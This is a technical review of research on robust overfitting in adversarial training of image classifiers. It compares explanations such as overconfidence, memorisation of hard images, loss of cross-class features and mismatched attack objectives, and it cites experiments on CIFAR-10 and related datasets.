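The best evidence that lower certainty helps comes from an experiment that compared training with and without DAC from the same starting weights. Zhang and colleagues trained networks for 200 epochs with standard adversarial training or TRADES, and for 120 epochs with MART. Every 20 epochs, they trained one copy of the current network for one more epoch with the original method alone and another with DAC added. The copy trained with DAC was consistently less certain about its adversarial examples and more robust.

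The two versions in this experiment differ only in their last epoch of training, so comparing them is more informative than comparing finished training runs, where small differences can add up in many ways over 200 epochs. Still, the experiment shows only that DAC's extra weight update helps, and the lower certainty could be a side effect.

In the 200-epoch runs, DAC also improved the networks saved at epochs 20 to 80. These had not begun to overfit, because the learning rate first drops at epoch 100. This suggests that DAC's examples are better to train on in general, but it does less to explain why robust accuracy falls later.

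If overconfidence drives the decline, DAC should help an overfitted network more than a fresh one. In a related test, one epoch of DAC improved the last checkpoint more than the best one, which supports this prediction. But an overfitted network has more robustness to regain, so other remedies might also help it more. Robust accuracy in that test also began to fall once the step size of DAC's first update, the one that lowers certainty, passed 1.3, even though certainty kept falling.

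### Other methods that lower certainty

Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) and consistency regularisation both reduce adversarial certainty on CIFAR-10, at both the best and last checkpoints, although neither method aims to do so. They conclude that certainty is a crucial property that methods can influence explicitly or implicitly.

The finding is consistent with certainty causing robust overfitting, but also with certainty being only a symptom of it. Both methods make it harder for the network to fit its training images exactly, and a network that fits them less closely usually has smaller gaps between its logits. To distinguish these explanations, one could compare networks with the same robust accuracy on the training set and check whether the less certain ones do better on the test set.

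The sizes of the effects don't fit the causal claim well either. AWP almost eliminates the late decline in robust accuracy, while DAC, which targets certainty directly, does not. For certainty to explain both results, AWP would have to limit the late rise in certainty far more than DAC does. Zhang and colleagues report that DAC significantly reduces the difference in certainty between the two checkpoints, but they give no numbers comparing DAC with AWP on this measure.

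### Students of confident teachers

Adversarial distillation provides different evidence because it lets researchers vary how certain the labels are. A small student network trains on adversarial examples to match a large robust teacher's class probabilities instead of one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of one. Lee and Chung (2025) found in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* that some of the most robust teachers produce poor students.

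The table shows four teachers for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The drop is how much the student's accuracy against PGD-20 falls from its best checkpoint to its last.

| Teacher | Teacher's certainty | Teacher, AutoAttack (%) | Student, AutoAttack (%) | Student's drop (points) | Adversarial variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | lower | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | lower | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.20 | 0.027 |
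| WideResNet-94-16 | higher | 73.71 | 44.07 | 5.44 | 0.083 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | higher | 63.38 | 41.08 | 7.01 | 0.306 |

The two confident teachers give low-entropy predictions on the adversarial examples made against the student, and only their students overfit badly. Teacher size doesn't explain the pattern, since the two confident teachers are the largest and the smallest.

The last column measures how much a student's predictions depend on the particular images it trained on:

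$$\text{AVar} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is one student's prediction for an adversarial test image, $\bar y$ is the normalised geometric mean of the predictions from students trained on different datasets, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Suppose there are two classes and two students disagree about an image. If one student gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the variance is 0.51. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.02, although the predicted labels are unchanged. Confident students therefore tend to have a higher variance regardless of accuracy, so the drop in robust accuracy is the more useful measure.

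Lee and Chung also changed the labels directly by mixing a growing share of the true label into the predictions of the WideResNet-70-16 teacher, whose students barely overfit. The student's adversarial variance rose steadily with that share, and across their experiments higher variance went with greater robust overfitting. Since the teacher stayed the same, this is closer to a test of cause and effect than a comparison of different teachers is.

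Mixing in the true label makes the target more certain, but it also dilutes the teacher's information about which other classes the image resembles. A better control would sharpen the teacher's probabilities while keeping the ranking of the wrong classes, or soften a one-hot label by spreading the remaining probability evenly.

The experiment also concerns the certainty of the target, whereas Zhang and colleagues focus on the certainty of the network's own predictions. Standard adversarial training is relevant to both, because its one-hot labels are like a teacher that is always right and completely certain. A student trained by a very confident teacher should therefore turn out much like a network trained without a teacher. In Lee and Chung's main results, the student of the WideResNet-28-10 scores 40.57% under AutoAttack with the same distillation method, and a network with standard adversarial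 training scores 40.85%.

Lee and Chung trace the problem to poor transfer of attacks from the student to the teacher. They call an adversarial example made by attacking the student transferable if the teacher's prediction for it is closer to the teacher's prediction under a direct attack than to its prediction for the clean image. Only 15% to 20% of the examples were transferable with the confident teachers, compared with 68% and 98% with the other two. After 90 epochs on all the data, further training on only the non-transferable examples led to pronounced robust overfitting, while training on only the transferable ones did not.

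The proposed remedy weights each training example by the entropy of the teacher's prediction. With WideResNet-94-16 as the teacher, this raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy to 50.34%, from 44.94% with the distillation method it builds on. The reported drop from best to last checkpoint was 0.93 points, down from 5.44 for the earlier baseline. The result is consistent with both explanations, because the examples that transfer poorly are mostly the ones the teacher is most certain about.

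### Memorising hard images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the damage comes instead from a minority of images that the network can fit only by memorising them. They score an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies it during training. The next table shows the effect of removing 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for a WideResNet-28-10. They tested robustness with adaptive auto attack (A³), an efficient attack meant, like AutoAttack, for reliable testing.

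| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing a fifth of the data made the network more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The training curves fit this result. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy started to rise on the hardest training images and fall on the test set. Accuracy on the easiest images hardly changed.

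Several further experiments suggest that the network memorises the hard images without learning much from them:

- **Leaving images out.** When the hardest 5,000 images were part of the training set, robust accuracy on them reached up to 100%. When they were not, it was about zero. The easiest 5,000 images got significant accuracy even when the network had never seen them.
- **Training on hard images alone.** With ordinary training, the hardest 10,000 images gave a clean accuracy of 77.60%, almost as good as the 78.46% from the easiest 10,000. With adversarial training, the easy images gave a robust accuracy of 39.56% and the hard ones 8.68%, which is below chance.
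- **Random labels.** Giving the hardest 5,000 images random labels lowered final robust accuracy only from 46.07% to 45.67%. Removing them raised it to 48.81%.

Networks misclassify these images most often, which makes the zero in the first experiment less surprising. The result with random labels is more informative. If correct labels add only 0.4 points, the network can't be learning much from these images that helps it resist attacks on others.

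Lee and colleagues back this up with a linear model in which each hard training image contains a feature that identifies it during training but is no longer robust on new images. The more hard images there are, the more weight the classifier moves from the robust feature to this one. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, its robust accuracy on normal test images is

$$R=\tfrac12\big[\Phi(a+g)+\Phi(a-g)\big],\qquad g=\frac{b\sqrt{m^2+n^2}}{m}$$

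where $a$ is the mean of the robust feature after the attack, $b$ is the classifier's bias and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Accuracy falls as $n$ grows, but only slightly. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and 40,000 normal examples, adding 10,000 hard ones lowers it from 81.2% to 81.1%, and with a bias of zero it has no effect. The theorem supports the direction of the result but can't account for its size.

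Some CIFAR-10 classes contain far more hard images than others, so removing the hardest images overall also changes the balance between classes. With TRADES, removing the hardest tenth of the whole training set raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.22%. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the change in class balance.

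### Softer labels for harder images

Removing images requires a cut-off, and the best cut-off varies with the perturbation budget. Lee and colleagues instead keep every image and soften its label according to its difficulty, a method they call difficulty-proportional label smoothing (DPLS). For the first 90 epochs, the algorithm counts how often the network misclassifies each unaltered image. It then rescales the counts to a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and gives the true class a target probability of

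$$\lambda_i = 1-(1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

The other classes share the remaining probability equally. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.5. The easiest image keeps its one-hot label, and an image with a score of 0.2 has a target of 0.9 for its true class. The hardest image has a target of 0.5 for its true class and about 0.06 for each wrong class.

The comparison includes ordinary label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount. Lee and colleagues set that amount to roughly match the average under DPLS. The table gives the percentage robust accuracy under A³ for standard adversarial training. STL-10 contains 5,000 larger training photographs in ten classes.

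| Dataset | No change | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | DPLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| SVHN | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| STL-10 | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |

On CIFAR-10, DPLS adds 2.23 points of robust accuracy and barely lowers clean accuracy (from 87.19% to 87.13%). Uniform smoothing adds 0.19 points. Both methods soften the labels equally on average, so average certainty can't be the most important factor, at least as far as the labels control it. Robust accuracy rose when Lee and colleagues softened only the labels of the hardest images and fell when they softened only those of the easiest.

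This is the strongest evidence against overconfidence as a general cause. Being too certain about hard images could still cause harm, but even there, certainty may not be the main factor. Lee and colleagues also tried keeping one-hot labels and giving harder images less weight in the loss, which brought robust accuracy to 53.20%. Limiting the influence of hard images therefore provides about 60% of the gain without any change to the labels.

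Smoothing also helps only up to a point. As λ fell from 0.9 to 0.3, robust accuracy rose from 52.37% to 54.29%, but it fell to 53.92% at λ = 0.1. Varying DAC's step size produced a similar pattern, with moderate reductions in certainty working best.

On SVHN, the network with DPLS scored 76.53% against PGD and 42.01% against A³. Lee and colleagues compare this gap to the effect of gradient masking and attribute it to the combination of SVHN, standard adversarial training and label smoothing. DAC's WideResNet-34 has a similar but smaller gap on the same dataset. Methods that lower certainty seem to need testing against a strong attack, particularly on SVHN.

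### Small losses and over-memorisation

A 2022 method by Yu and colleagues appears to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that removing the easiest images made their network less robust. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method combines AWP with a way to prevent overfitting on images with a small loss, which seem to be the easy ones.

The two findings may be compatible, because they rest on different measurements taken at different times. Lee and colleagues score an image by its history up to epoch 90. The loss reflects the network's state when it is measured, so a hard image also has a small loss once the network has memorised it. If the harmful small-loss images late in training are mostly ones that were hard at epoch 90, both accounts describe the same memorisation. Tracking each image's loss through the learning-rate drop would show how much the two groups overlap.

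Lin (2025) extends the memorisation explanation in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, arguing that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting share one behaviour, in which the network over-memorises particular training patterns and generalises worse as a result. On this view, high certainty would be a sign that the network has memorised a pattern. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' account, Lin's predicts that a remedy for memorisation should also work in ordinary training, where there are no adversarial examples to be overconfident about.

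### Features that classes share

In a 2025 study of cross-class features, Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to a change in the features the network uses. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels are a cross-class feature, while the shape of a car's roof is specific to one class. Early in adversarial training, both kinds of feature lower the loss. Later, using wheels to recognise a car becomes a disadvantage because it also raises the score for "truck", which training with one-hot labels penalises. The network stops using wheels and relies on the roof, although wheels would have helped it tell a car from a frog.

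An example shows how this could both raise certainty and reduce robustness. Suppose the classes are car, truck and frog, and a training photograph shows a car.

| | Using roof and wheels | Using the roof only |
|---|---|---|
| Logits on the training image | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Variance of the logits | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Logits on a new image under attack | (2.5, 2, 1.5) | (1, 0, 1.5) |
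| Prediction for the new image | car | frog |

In the first column, the roof and the wheels each add 2 to the score for "car", and the wheels also add 2 to the score for "truck". In the second column, the network ignores the wheels and gives the roof twice the weight, which lowers the training loss and makes the network more certain. On the new image, an attack removes three-quarters of the roof's evidence and adds 1.5 to the score for "frog". Only the first network gets the answer right. The second network's error comes from ignoring the wheels, not from its higher certainty.

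To measure cross-class features, Wei and colleagues calculate how much each feature in the last layer contributes to a class's logit, averaged over adversarial test images of that class. They then compute the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors for each pair of classes and add up the positive values. This total, called the class attribution similarity, can be at most 90 with ten classes. The table shows how it changed during training on CIFAR-10.

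| Training budget | Similarity, epoch 10 | Similarity, best | Similarity, last | Drop in robust accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Similarity rises to a peak at the best checkpoint and then falls by half or more. With larger budgets, the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose, and robust accuracy falls less. At a budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, similarity did not change significantly. The pattern also held on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, under the ℓ2 norm, and with a vision transformer.

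Cosine similarity doesn't change when all the logits grow by the same factor, so it isn't simply another measure of certainty. But the evidence is still correlational. Wei and colleagues show that shared features disappear as robustness falls, and they don't test what happens if the network keeps those features while everything else stays the same.

Their theorems fill part of the gap for a linear classifier with three classes, where each class has one feature of its own and shares another with each of the other two. Above a certain perturbation budget, adversarial training gives the shared features no weight, even though some weight would always raise the probability of a correct answer under attack. Label smoothing raises the budget at which this happens. This could explain why soft labels help, and in their experiments a network trained by distillation kept most of its shared features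 to the end of training. But soft labels also limit certainty, so the distillation results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### An attack with the wrong objective

The remaining explanation blames the training attack. In standard adversarial training, the attack raises the same cross-entropy that the network lowers. For the network, this makes sense. A misclassified image has a true-class probability of at most one half, so its loss $L$ is at least ln 2, and therefore

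$$\mathbf 1[\text{wrong label}] \;\le\; \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Pushing the loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label, because the loss sets an upper bound on the error. This bound doesn't help the attack, since raising it doesn't necessarily raise the error.

BETA-AT, the method from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, therefore gives the two sides different objectives:

$$\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big[\max_{k\ne y_i} z_k(x_i+\delta)-z_{y_i}(x_i+\delta)\Big]$$

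BETA-AT is a non-zero-sum game, since one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss. It avoids the late decline in robust accuracy, even though its one-hot labels still push the network to become more certain. If the network's certainty rises as much as under standard training, overconfidence isn't enough to cause robust overfitting. If its certainty stays low, the result doesn't settle whether overconfidence is the cause.

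Cross-entropy and classification error differ from the first epoch, but robust accuracy starts to fall only after the learning rate drops, so the mismatch alone can't explain the timing. Something else has to change at that point. Memorisation is a plausible candidate, because smaller weight updates let the network fit individual images more precisely.

### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these explanations could describe parts of one process. By the time the learning rate drops, the network has learned the easy images, so the hard ones dominate its updates. Training on one-hot labels pushes the network to separate each hard image from every other class, and it does this by dropping shared features and relying on details of individual images. Its logits spread out and its certainty rises. Wei and colleagues themselves include memorisation in their account. In such a process, certainty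 would be mainly a symptom of overfitting, though it could worsen the overfitting by further shrinking the gradients from easy images.

To find out which part matters most, researchers could make several copies of a network just before the learning rate drops, then continue training each with one thing changed.

| Change to the copy | Explanation it supports if the decline shrinks |
|---|---|
| Lower certainty about easy images only | Overconfidence in general |
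| Lower certainty about hard images only, by the same total amount | Overconfidence about hard images, or memorisation |
| Remove the hard images and let certainty rise on the rest | Memorisation |
| Keep class attribution similarity at its peak, with one-hot labels | Loss of cross-class features |
| Attack the margin instead of the cross-entropy | Mismatched objectives |

Each copy would need the same number of weight updates, a record of its certainty on training and test images, and a test with AutoAttack at every saved checkpoint. The certainty measurements are essential because several of these changes could lower certainty as a side effect.

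Lee and colleagues have already come close to running two of these tests. They found that softer labels on easy images reduce robust accuracy, which is evidence against overconfidence in general as the cause, although they controlled the labels and not the network's own certainty. They also trained a network on 10,000 hard and 10,000 randomly chosen images until the learning rate dropped, then continued on different parts of the data. Robust test accuracy fell whenever the hard images stayed in, and it rose when training continued on the random images alone. In this last run, the network had another hundred epochs to grow certain about a small set of images. If its logit variance rose as much as in the other runs, certainty can rise without robust overfitting.
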